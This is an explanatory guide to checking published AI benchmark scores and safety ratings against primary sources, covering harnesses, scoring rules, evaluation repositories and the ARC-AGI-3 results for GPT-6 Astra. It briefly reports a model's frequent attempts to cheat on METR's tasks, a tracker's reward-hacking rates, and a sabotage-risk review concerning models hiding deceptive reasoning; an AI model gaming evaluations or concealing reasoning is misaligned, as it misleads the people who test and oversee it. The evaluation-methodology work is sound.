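# Checking published AI safety ratings and benchmark scores against primary sources

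## What a published AI safety rating or benchmark score is made from

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a method for marking them, and a benchmark score is an AI model's mark on those tasks, usually a percentage. A safety rating is a letter or level that somebody gives to a model, or to the company behind it, based on benchmarks or other evidence, such as published policies. People who decide whether to deploy or regulate a system rely on both scores and ratings, but they seldom see the test itself. They see a result that several parties have already handled, each adding something and leaving something out.

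In the automated tests that produce most scores, a program, often another language model, marks the answers, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of AI institutes. NIST, the US standards institute, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments that closed in March 2026, that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation are "only beginning to emerge".

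The simplest product to check is a single benchmark score. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI-3 set of unfamiliar puzzle games, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's model scored 62.7%. A safety grade for a model can follow a fixed formula. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, known as AILuminate, sorts chat systems into five levels by comparing their share of violating answers with that of a reference model. For company report cards, such as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), outside reviewers use their judgement to assign grades. A composite index, such as the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, combines several benchmarks into one number. A community repository, such as Every Eval Ever, stores other people's results in a common format. The last type is the written summary, such as the chapter on responsible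 AI in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

### From the test items to the run record

A benchmark's name and a percentage score do not show which items a model was tested on, or how many. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a score of 7.8% on the benchmark for the company's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, but 13.3% on the public tasks with the official software. The research organisation Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested its models o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, because of trouble with the infrastructure.

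The tester then gives the items to the model through a harness, the software that presents the tasks, runs the model's tools and collects its answers. Some writers call it a scaffold when the model acts as an agent. The tester also chooses a prompt, a reasoning effort, a limit on the length of the answer and a temperature, which controls how random the output is. Epoch AI compared four public code libraries that run GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of 198 questions, and found that their prompts differed and their default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1. But when Epoch varied the prompt and temperature for one model, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread too small to be statistically significant on so few questions.

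The harness matters far more on tasks where the model acts over many steps. Epoch reports that changing the harness alone shifted scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The company that serves the model can also affect the score. Some providers cut answers short. Amazon Bedrock did not receive the reasoning effort setting that Epoch had requested through an intermediary, so three supposedly different levels performed alike, and anyone who published those results in good faith would have mislabeled them.

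ARC-AGI-3 supplies the clearest recent case. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI built for the purpose. Here are the scores at three of the six reasoning efforts:

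| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at full effort. OpenAI had already argued, about GPT-5.6 Sol, that a test should use the settings its customers use, because if a harness discards a model's reasoning after every move, the score partly reflects the harness. ARC Prize wants a neutral interface so that it can compare models from different companies, and Epoch AI adds that tailoring a harness to each model risks tuning it to the test. Both positions are reasonable, but they suit different purposes, and the Standard column is the one to use for comparing different companies' models.

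A run on any harness produces a run record containing the prompts, outputs, tool calls, settings, errors and item-by-item marks. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source testing software, arranges its logs in levels. UK AISI's *Log Dataframes* lists these as the whole evaluation, the individual sample (one test item, with its input, scores and errors), the message and the event. The transcript is the step-by-step part of the record, showing what the model received, wrote and did on one task. Even this record is incomplete. For example, ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that its Provider Adapter carries forward.

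### From the run record to a score

A score comes from applying a reporting rule to a run record. The rule specifies how to extract and mark an answer, what counts as an attempt and how to average. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) point out in *Rollout Cards* that two scores can differ because the runs differ, because the analysts read different parts of the same runs, or because they applied different rules to the same parts. A reader cannot tell which of these reasons applies from the published score alone.

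A score can depend heavily on the rule for counting cheating attempts. METR (2026), an independent testing organisation, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks to estimate its "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The model tried to cheat more often than any public model METR had run in the same harness. According to R&D World, METR's standard rule of counting those attempts as failures gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, while counting them as successes gave more than 270. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval was so wide because discarding the attempts also removed the data for several of the longest tasks. METR declined to endorse any of the three estimates.

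Most scoring rules are less visible. Masters and colleagues audited 50 popular code repositories for training and testing models and found none that showed, next to the headline score, how many runs had failed, crashed or been skipped. In 31 of the entries they scored, the code dropped failures without visibly counting them. They also describe an older case in which identical copies of the model LLaMA-65B scored 63.7 on the knowledge test MMLU under one group's code and 48.8 under another's. The two groups used different prompts and extracted answers differently. Neither published its prompts and outputs, so an outsider could not recompute one group's score under the other's rule.

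Averaging also discards the item-level results (the marks for each question), so readers can't tell from the average whether two models with the same score failed the same questions.

### From the score to the headline

A result is first-party if the developer tested its own model and third-party if anyone else did. Usually only one kind is available. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined roughly 100,000 published results and found that only one party had reported results for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. When they grouped results by model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of the minimum settings a second tester would need, such as the temperature or output limit.

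Developers choose what to show. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3 in its opening paragraphs but names the harness only in a footnote. A note under the tables says that every score is the highest achieved at any effort level. This reporting rule slightly favours the developer, because the best of several runs is partly luck. Here, it meant reporting 99.9% at high effort instead of 98.6% at maximum effort. The table puts this score beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which comes from the Standard harness.

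A leaderboard or composite index adds comparisons and weights but removes most of the remaining detail. Reuel and colleagues give the example of a claim that GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH, which refers to one aggregator's reported score on MATH-500, one subset of one version of that benchmark. Newsletters leave out even more. The blogger Zvi, in *AI #195*, placed the later model GPT-6.2 Astra level with Anthropic's Claude Fable on Epoch's index and "only behind by three on Artificial Analysis". The newsletter gives no version number for either index, so someone checking the claim has very little to look up.

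News coverage of the Astra launch was inconsistent in reporting the test conditions. Buntz (2026) mentioned the custom adapter in the headline, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admits that its own launch story compared 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning the harness. The like-for-like increase is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still an enormous jump.

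Some news stories about a score are based on other news stories. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which credits TechCrunch, covers a tracker by the safety company Gray Swan. It gives GPT-6.2 Astra a 0.8% rate of reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in the scoring) "across 25 scenarios". One lapse in 25 would be 4%, so either Gray Swan ran each scenario several times, with one lapse in 125 runs as the simplest fit, or the percentage is an average of scores finer than yes or no. The article doesn't specify which, so a reader who wants to know how firm the 0.8% is has to go back to TechCrunch or Gray Swan.

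Machine-written summaries can introduce errors of their own, some of them purely mechanical. For example, copying the ARC-AGI-3 row of OpenAI's launch table as plain text can run the footnote mark "1" into the next cell, which turns Sol's 7.8% into 17.8%.

### Which source is primary

The primary source is the document or data closest to the measurement, so it changes with the claim. If the claim is that OpenAI announced 99.9%, the launch announcement is primary, preferably in a dated copy, because TNW, drawing on reporting by Fortune, found that five metrics in it had changed after publication. If the claim is that ARC Prize measured 62.7%, ARC Prize's own table is primary. A social media post is not, even if it comes from someone inside the organisation. For example, TNW noticed that François Chollet of ARC Prize had given the figure as 66%. If the claim is about what Astra did in a particular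 game, only the run record is primary.

The same goes for a system card, the report that a developer publishes about a model at release. It is a primary source for what the developer reported, but a secondary source for what the model did, for which the logs are primary. A card can omit basic details about a test. Two Stanford researchers quoted by TNW looked up an internal hallucination test in Astra's system card and could not find even the number of test items. A developer's table may also contain figures copied from elsewhere. OpenAI's table, for example, has a row for the Artificial Analysis index, for which Artificial Analysis is the source. When reviewers grade a company, there may be no test run, and the closest thing to a run record is the grading sheet.

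### One invented score, followed to the end

Two honest parties can easily publish different numbers for one model. In an invented example, a developer called Northfield has a model called Larch, and the benchmark consists of 200 office jobs. Larch passes a job if it finishes the work without opening files it isn't permitted to open.

Northfield runs Larch on 200 jobs in its own harness, with the memory features its customers get. Ten jobs crash because a virtual machine fails to start. Northfield excludes them, reasoning that the model never had a chance to attempt them. An independent tester runs the same jobs in the plain harness it uses for every model. It counts its eight crashes as failures, because excluding crashes would also excuse any that a model caused. An index then averages each party's score with Larch's results on three other benchmarks (70, 58 and 62), and a ratings site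 gives a B for 65 or higher.

| | Northfield | Independent tester |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | 152 | 131 |
| Crashes | 10, left out | 8, counted as failures |
| Score | 152/190 = 80.0% | 131/200 = 65.5% |
| Composite index | 67.5 | 63.9 |
| Grade | B | C |

A checker needs both run records, not just the two percentages, to work out how much each cause contributed to the 14.5-point gap. Northfield's record scores 152/200, or 76.0%, under the tester's rule, so the treatment of crashes explains 4 points and the harness, the settings and chance explain the other 10.5. The tester's record scores 131/192, or 68.2%, under Northfield's rule, so by this calculation the treatment of crashes explains only 2.7 points. Because the split depends on which record is rescored, a careful checker reports both results.

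Now a newspaper picks up Northfield's 80.0% and writes that Larch is unsafe one time in five.

### Three questions to keep apart

The newspaper copied the figure correctly. Northfield did publish 80.0%, and the newspaper's "one in five" is the remaining 20%. Checking whether a figure was copied correctly takes two documents and a few minutes.

To check whether a score was computed correctly, the checker needs the run record and the reporting rule. Under Northfield's rule, the score is 152 out of 190, or 80.0%, so the calculation is correct even if the checker dislikes the rule.

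A news report can misstate what a score measures even when the numbers behind it are correct. Suppose the transcripts show that in 30 of the 38 failures Larch only failed to finish the job, and in the other 8 it opened a forbidden file. Then it broke the permission rule in 8 of 190 attempts, about 4%, and the newspaper's sentence is wrong.

Disputes get muddled when people answer one of these questions with evidence about another. The 99.9% for Astra matches ARC Prize's table, but comparing it with a 7.8% from a different harness was an error of meaning that proofreading would not have caught. Company grades can be misread in a similar way. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* warns that the Future of Life Institute's scores do not certify how safely individual models perform, so a buyer who reads a company's C+ as a statement about its chatbot has misunderstood the grade,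 even after copying it correctly.

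## Tracing a figure back to whoever measured it

A checker takes all three questions to the people who ran the test, because they hold the run record. To find them, the checker writes out the full claim, follows the citations until someone claims to have measured the figure, saves a copy of each page along the way, and notes what is still missing.

### Writing out the claim

A claim that a model scored 42.2% on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of published research, doesn't identify the model. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) lists six results for the benchmark, and two of them are 42.2%. One is for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 in the Claude Code harness, and the other is for the later Opus 4.5 in a harness called CORE-Agent. With the harnesses swapped, Opus 4.1 scored 51.1% and Opus 4.5 scored 77.8%, so which model scores higher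 depends on the harness.

A full specification has the following fields.

| Field | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version or dated snapshot, and the reasoning effort |
| Benchmark | Version, and the split (the subset of items) |
| Metric | What the number counts, and how the tester averaged it |
| Harness | Name and version |
| Tools | What the model could use, such as a code interpreter or web search |
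| Attempts | Tries allowed per item, and the number of full runs |
| Date | When the test ran, as well as when somebody published the result |
| Tester | Who ran it |

The name of a metric often doesn't tell you how a figure was calculated. Perplexity, for example, measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better, but papers use the name for both per-token and per-word figures (tokens are the word fragments a model reads). Batzner and colleagues show that the same total error for the model Llama-2-7B gives a perplexity of 5.47 when divided by the number of tokens and 8.79 when divided by the number of words.

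The number of attempts is just as easy to lose. The software developer Simon Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.2% "within four attempts" on SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering. Without those three words, the figure reads as a success rate for a single attempt.

Most claims come with only two or three of these fields filled in, and it is a mistake to assume the usual values for the rest. Temperature, for example, has no usual default, since the four code libraries that Epoch AI compared had defaults anywhere from 0 to 1.

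### Following the citations

Each page that reports a score was written either by someone who ran the test or by someone who copied the result. People who ran the test tend to describe their settings, costs and failed runs in the first person, while those who copied the result tend to give a link or a logo. If there is no link, the best search is for the exact figure, including decimals, and the benchmark's name. A score in a developer's technical report isn't necessarily the developer's own measurement, since developers may copy competitors' scores from each other's reports.

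The checker compares each new page with the specification and notes any field that has changed. Sometimes the last author in the chain neither ran the test nor names anyone who did. The correct entry is then "source not found", even if fifty other sites repeat the number.

Saved copies protect against later edits, such as those to OpenAI's launch post for Astra. According to TNW, the post listed the model's hallucination rate as 4.2% in the first archived snapshot, 2% by 5.20pm, and later 4.2% again. Someone who checked a news story against the live post that evening could have accused a careful reporter of an error. Other people can verify the date of a copy in a public web archive, and a local copy is a useful backup where the archive fails to capture an interactive table.

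Finally, the checker writes "not stated" in every field that is still empty and names the pages searched, because a blank could mean that nobody looked.

### Looking up the path of a score

Two public projects have already done part of this work. Every Eval Ever is a repository where volunteers deposit evaluation results. Evaluation Cards, by Reuel and colleagues, draws on that repository, adds descriptions of the benchmarks and models, and shows what is missing from each result.

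Evaluation Cards replaces the usual trio of model, benchmark name and score with a path of five levels. This is how it resolves the earlier example, GPT-5's 0.994 on MATH:

| Level | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Related benchmarks with a common subject or origin | MATH |
| Composite | A collection that presents several benchmarks together | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One test with its own items and scoring method | MATH-500 |
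| Split | A subcategory of the benchmark | advanced-math |
| Metric | The scoring rule | accuracy |

Some benchmarks don't belong to a composite, so their paths skip that level. A path shows what somebody tested but not how, because the harness, reasoning effort and date are not among the five levels. Two scores at the end of the same path can therefore differ widely. For GPT-5 on MATH-500, Reuel and colleagues found scores from three organisations, ranging from 84.7% at LLM Stats to 98.9% at Artificial Analysis. LLM Stats is a catalogue of scores, so a checker would have to follow its source link.

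The paper's introduction traces 0.994 to Artificial Analysis, but its appendix, which describes the site on June 4, 2026, gives that organisation's score as 98.9%. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The record may have changed between the two drafts, or Artificial Analysis may have published results for two settings. Listing the date and reasoning effort beside each number would probably have resolved the discrepancy.

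### The source fields in Every Eval Ever

For a checker, the most useful part of an Every Eval Ever record is the group of fields about where the result came from.

| Field | What it records |
|---|---|
| Source type | "Documentation" for a result copied from a leaderboard or paper, "evaluation run" for one taken from a test run |
| Source organisation | Who provided the result |
| Evaluator relationship | Whether the tester was the model's developer, an independent party or the contributor of the record |
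| Source data | Where the test items came from: a web link, a dataset on the Hugging Face platform, or a private set |
| Evaluation timestamp | When the test ran (optional) |
| Retrieved timestamp | When somebody created the record (required) |

The record also covers the model, how the tester accessed it, the generation settings, and what the metric means. A companion file can hold each item's prompt, output and score.

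A detailed record saves a lot of searching. Reuel and colleagues print one for Kimi K2 Thinking on GPQA Diamond. It names the AI company Writer as an independent tester, lists the harness as version 0.3.0 of Writer's software, and dates the run to April 18, 2026. The score of 0.8434 corresponds to 167 right answers out of 198. According to the record, Writer took the questions from a different upload than the one listed on the benchmark's card, so a careful checker would confirm that the two sets match.

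Most records contain much less detail. By May 2026 the repository had more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models. Batzner and colleagues found that its 31 source formats, weighted equally, supplied the temperature for an average of 23% of their results and the company serving the model for 27%. Across all individual results, the serving company is unknown or missing for 98%, because the largest sources provide the least detail. The project deliberately accepts partial records because a strict standard would exclude most existing results.

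The repository also relies on second-hand sources. About 71% of its runs list alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers, as the source organisation. alphaXiv only collected these scores, so the checker still has to open the paper to find out who did the testing, or whether the paper copied the score too.

Duplicate names and records also complicate the search. In the list of most-tested models, "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" has 610 runs and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" has 604, so a search for one spelling misses about half the results. The repository's software warns contributors about likely duplicate results but doesn't reject them, and the maintainers don't rule on which of two valid runs is correct. Both MMLU scores for LLaMA-65B, for instance, are kept as valid records. This is sensible for an archive, but the number of matching records doesn't show how many people tested the model,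 because five entries may all come from one run.

Evaluation Cards tries to merge such variants automatically. Its developers checked random samples of 200 names each and found that the software had correctly matched 98.3% of model names, 86.7% of metric names and only 77.4% of benchmark names. They had refined the matching rules on the same data, so the software may do worse on new entries. It is best to use both sites to find candidates and then open the original page. On Evaluation Cards, it also helps to switch from the default summary view to the research view, which lists the missing fields by name.

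### How much of the public record can a checker trace?

Reuel and colleagues used Evaluation Cards to audit public reporting as a whole. They collected about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, with English-language benchmarks and the largest models overrepresented. They grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The minimum settings they looked for were the temperature and output limit. For tests of agents, they also looked for the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.

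Of all combinations, 48,698 (96.5%) fell short. The output limit was missing from 95.6% of all combinations and the temperature from 93.9%. No agent test had its plan or limits on record. The audit's bar was low, as it didn't ask for random seeds or hardware details.

A missing field doesn't prove that the tester kept it secret. The audit could count only what was in the repository in machine-readable form, and a temperature mentioned in a paper's appendix can easily be left out. The fields for an agent's plan and limits match settings that the Inspect software logs, so people who use other software may have published the same facts under other names. The 96.5% is best read as the share of results for which a checker has to go back to the source to look for the settings, and some of those searches will succeed.

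The comparison between developers and outsiders has the same weakness. In the 180 pairs of model and benchmark where both the developer and a third party had reported results, the developers' entries filled 0.0% of the basic fields on average, against only 16.6% for the third parties. Reuel and colleagues conclude that the gap is worse when developers report their own results. That is probably right, but third parties are also more likely to submit logs straight from a harness, while developers publish tables and footnotes that somebody has to transcribe.

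The audit's other main figure is that 98.2% of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs have results from only one party. Errors in matching names inflate this figure somewhat, because the software misses a second tester if it files one benchmark under two names. But the errors would have to be enormous to change the conclusion that most published scores have no second measurement to compare with, so a reader who traces one has to rely on a single organisation's report. The share of results that come from the developer alone is 15.1% for agent benchmarks, 12.5% for general ones and 0.8% for safety benchmarks.

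### Why the audit has two rates of disagreement

When several parties reported on the same model and benchmark, the audit flagged any gap larger than 5% of the metric's scale. It gives the rate of these disagreements as 7.2% in one place and 51.9% in another. The two figures have different denominators and mean different things, although the appendix calls them equivalent.

The 7.2% is a share of the model-benchmark pairs with more than one reporting party. Those make up 1.8% of all 49,865 pairs, or about 900, so roughly 65 pairs contained a disagreement. The 51.9% is a share of 181 groups, each made up of scores from several organisations for the same model, benchmark and metric. Of these groups, 94 contained a disagreement, which is more than 65 because one pair can include several metrics.

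There are only 181 groups of comparable scores, so at least roughly 700 of the 900 pairs have none. One organisation might have reported accuracy and the other a different measure, for example. Those pairs are included in the 7.2% figure alongside the pairs that agreed, even though they couldn't have shown a disagreement. The 51.9% is the better measure of how often two organisations' comparable scores differ noticeably.

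That figure also has problems. The 5% threshold ignores chance, so it will flag some harmless differences on small benchmarks. Other gaps may come from comparing scores that don't measure the same thing. In the audit's example, Hugging Face reported a score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, while a group called Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, and a 41-point gap would be expected if the two had tested different ones. A checker should fill in the model field for both scores before treating the gap as a dispute.

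### One trace in full: GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

In September 2026, TNW ran the headline "OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model". The article gives two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%. It includes much of the specification, such as the harness and reasoning effort for each score, and makes clear that ARC Prize ran both. It omits the split and the number of runs. It also calls the adapter OpenAI's, which could lead a hasty reader to record the 99.9% as OpenAI's measurement.

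The next source to check is the developer. In its launch post, OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who calls Astra "the best model we’ve ever tested". "We" refers to ARC Prize, so the checker would look there next. In the Japanese version of the post, however, OpenAI translates this as the best model that OpenAI has ever tested, and also credits OpenAI with setting the human baseline. Someone reading only that version could reasonably stop there and record a third-party result as first-party.

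The number also varies at this stage. According to TNW, the draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch had 98.6%, and the live post had 99.99%. ARC Prize's table contains 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, both from the Provider Adapter. So the change from the draft looks like a switch to a different row of the same table, without a new test. The table doesn't contain 99.99%, which may be an error by TNW or come from a short-lived version of the post. Only a saved copy of the post could settle which.

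On his blog, Willison repeats the 99.9% figure but names the harness, gives the cost of both runs and credits ARC Prize, so readers can trace the figure to the tester in one step.

The trail ends at ARC Prize, which writes about its own harnesses, its own runs and what it spent on them. With its page open, the specification looks like this:

| Field | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
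| Model | GPT-6 Astra, snapshot not stated | GPT-6 Astra, snapshot not stated |
| Reasoning effort | max | high |
| Benchmark and split | ARC-AGI-3, Semi-Private | ARC-AGI-3, Semi-Private |
| Metric | Takes account of action efficiency, formula not stated | Same |
| Harness | Standard | Provider Adapter |
| Tools | None described | None described |
| Number of runs | Not stated | Not stated |
| Token limit | Not stated | Not stated |
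| Cost | $26,098 | $18,817 |
| Date | Published September 3, 2026, date of run not stated | Same |
| Tester | ARC Prize | ARC Prize |

Both figures TNW printed are therefore correct, and so is its statement about who measured them. But the two scores differ in reasoning effort as well as harness. To isolate the harness's effect, the checker has to compare scores at equal effort. The gap is 35.9 points at maximum effort and 45.1 at high effort, compared with 37.2 between the two headline figures.

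The other rows in ARC Prize's table help to show how reliable this result is. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort but 35.2% with no reasoning effort. ARC Prize doesn't comment on the difference, and without the number of runs a reader can't tell whether a little reasoning hurt the model or one run went badly. Small differences between neighbouring rows deserve little weight for the same reason, but the effect of the harness is far too large to dismiss on those grounds.

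The metric field needs care because most readers will take 62.7% as the share of games Astra solved. ARC Prize explains that the benchmark also measures how many actions a player needs. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, in tests with about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize doesn't give the formula for turning this comparison into a percentage.

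Even a primary source can be misread. The summary at the top of ARC Prize's page states that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, but the page mentions only further down that this was in the Provider Adapter at maximum effort. The 62.7% in the same summary comes from a different test.

A lookup in Every Eval Ever might not have prevented that. The repository has a program that copies ARC Prize's leaderboard. Batzner and colleagues mention that it keeps the score, the cost per task and the total cost, but they don't mention the harness. If the program doesn't keep the harness, a checker would have to tell Astra's two results apart by their cost.

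ARC Prize refers to a full leaderboard, an open-source testing repository and a written testing policy. It also cites replays of Astra's play by game and frame, so a reader can look for the exact moment behind a claim about Astra's behaviour. For example, it cites frame 219 of the game s5i5, where the model's notes record the lengths of several mechanisms. It is unclear from the page whether the replays include the Semi-Private games behind the two scores, and the page lists no results for individual games. A reader can use the page to confirm that ARC Prize reported 62.7%, but needs more data to recompute the figure.

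## What access checkers have to the underlying data

Testers open their records to very different degrees, which determines the questions a checker can settle.

| What the checker gets | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Headline score | Whether others copied the score correctly | Whether the tester calculated it correctly |
| Item-level results | Whether the marks add up to the score, and on which items two runs differ | Whether the marks are right |
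| Full transcripts | Whether the marks are right, and whether the model cheated or the software failed | Whether a new run would score the same |
| Test items and grader | Whether a new run scores about the same | What happened in runs that the tester didn't publish |
| Internal records and staff | Whether the public account matches what the developer knows | Whatever lies outside the agreed scope |

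Few testers offer all of this, and they don't always offer it in this order. Anyone can rerun a benchmark whose questions and grader are public, even if the original tester kept its transcripts private. An outside reviewer may read a company's confidential files but be unable to show readers any test items.

### Scores, marks and transcripts

Most published results are headline scores without the underlying data. A checker can see whether copies of a score match and, if the tester gives the number of items, whether the score is possible. On GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions, for example, 166 correct answers make 83.8% and 167 make 84.3%, so a single run can't score 84.0%. An average over several runs can.

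Item-level results allow much more checking than averages, which show only that scores differ. METR releases the outcome of each run behind its time-horizon estimates but keeps most of the tasks private. Stanford University's HELM benchmark suite publishes the prompts and outputs along with the marks. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen HELM benchmarks and compared each item's new mark with the official one. On WikiFact, a test of factual recall, about 92% of the marks agreed, and random sampling probably explains the rest. On a reasoning test, the official records for the open model Pythia contained only empty answers, all marked zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low but non-zero scores. On a third test, the official run and the rerun used different examples because a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows.

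Agent benchmarks have some of the most open archives of transcripts. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) publishes the transcripts of its runs as encrypted files to keep web crawlers from collecting the tasks as training text. Checkers can still read them because the decryption software is public. The SWE-bench submissions archive stores each model's proposed code change for each problem, the log of the tests run on it and, for many entries, the agent's transcript. A checker can rerun the tests on these code changes without paying for new model answers.

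Other testers are more selective about what they release. Epoch AI links to the logs of many of its runs, but most of the problems in its FrontierMath benchmark are private, and a full log would reveal them. ARC Prize offers replays of games. UK AISI's Inspect records everything in a standard format, but whoever runs the test decides who may read the log.

### What twelve benchmark papers disclose

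To rerun a test, a checker needs the items, the grader and a description of the original setup. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) examines how much of this information benchmark papers provide. Moghadasi and Ghaderi had found two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points. After an afternoon reading both reports and the code repository, they still couldn't tell which one to cite.

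The sample consists of twelve papers that introduced well-known benchmarks, eight for agents and four for older, static tests such as MMLU. Each paper received 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial disclosure or 0 for none in each of five fields. Its overall score is the average of the fields that apply.

| Field | What the paper should state | Agent papers | Static papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
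| Harness | Software, tools, stopping rule and test environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Inference settings | Model, sampling method, number of passes and run date | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, time or money spent | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failure breakdown | Number of failures of each type | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

For a rerun, the most serious gap is the test environment. An agent usually works inside a container, a packaged copy of an operating system and its software. Papers often identify the container by a tag, such as "latest", but the container's owner can later attach the same tag to a different one. A digest is more reliable because it is computed from the container's contents and changes whenever they do. None of the eight agent papers gave a digest, so someone who follows their instructions a year later may get a different environment without noticing.

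The scores are reported to two decimal places but are less precise than that. A single auditor assigned them in one pass, and for two of the agent papers, OSWorld and MLE-bench, the auditor relied on the abstract and the repository because a web version of the paper failed to load. The rules also produced some uneven results. AgentBench got full marks for inference settings because it stated its sampling method and number of passes. SWE-bench also stated both but got 0.5 because it didn't name the software that ran its open model, even though AgentBench left that out too. The paper's text gives all eight agent papers 0.5 for identity, but its table gives AgentBench 1.0, and the average of 0.56 matches the table.

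In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's own figures, the harness field, which doesn't apply to static tests, raises the agent papers' average, although they suggest the opposite. The agent papers average 0.44 on harness and 0.38 overall, so removing the field would lower their average to 0.36. The gap with the static papers comes from identity, cost and failure breakdowns.

The audit covers papers that introduced benchmarks, some of them years old, so it doesn't measure how developers report scores today. A low audit score also doesn't mean the experiment was poor. The auditor found omissions but no false statements. The finding that digests are missing is the most reliable, since it hardly depends on judgement.

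### Why testers withhold data, and what they offer instead

The most common reason for withholding test items is that they might leak into training data, and a model could then answer from memory. MLCommons hides AILuminate's official prompts for this reason. Transcripts of biological or cyber tests may contain instructions that would help an attacker, and transcripts of real use contain customers' private data. Developers also want to protect trade secrets, such as how much computing power they used for training.

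Deeper access creates security risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party audits of AI companies, warns that auditors' access could expose valuable assets to leaks, theft or sabotage. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) makes the same point about a company's own auditors, and names model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training systems as especially sensitive.

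Each of these reasons justifies withholding only part of the record. The risk of a leak justifies hiding the questions, but a tester who cites it can still publish item-level marks, because a list showing that item 17 passed and item 18 failed reveals nothing about the questions. Trade secrets may justify hiding the size of a training run, but they hardly justify hiding the number of crashes in a test.

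Testers can give checkers partial access to the data in several ways. They can black out the dangerous passages of a transcript, release it only to people who register and accept conditions, or publish some items with full transcripts and hold back the rest. If some items are public, a checker can examine the grader on those and compare the model's scores on the public and withheld items. A gap doesn't prove a leak, though, because the two sets may differ in difficulty or in the harness used.

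When even a sample of the records is too sensitive to release, the developer can show the records to a trusted reviewer, who publishes a judgement. The developer can also sign a statement about facts that outsiders cannot see. A signed statement puts the developer's claim on record but adds no evidence, so it works best when a reviewer can question it.

### Two confidential reviews

In 2025, METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning actions by the models themselves that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) states that the reviewers read the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, samples of data from earlier alignment tests, and the internal evidence behind a ruling on model capabilities.

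METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions in writing. One was that METR could see the model's raw reasoning instead of a summary. Another was that Anthropic hadn't penalised the model for reasoning about deception or cheating, because such training could teach it to hide those thoughts. Anthropic completed the list, but METR couldn't publish the answers.

Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. A signed statement alone would have left that claim in place, but METR asked for details. Anthropic then looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

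To test the written answers further, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR had completed only one interview when it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is weak evidence. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer model.

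Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication under a nondisclosure agreement and made no changes. During the review, METR's list of objections shrank from 17 minor and 6 significant issues to 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of the final issues were new, so the drop understates how many earlier ones disappeared. METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion but thought the report might express too much confidence about detecting hidden misbehaviour.

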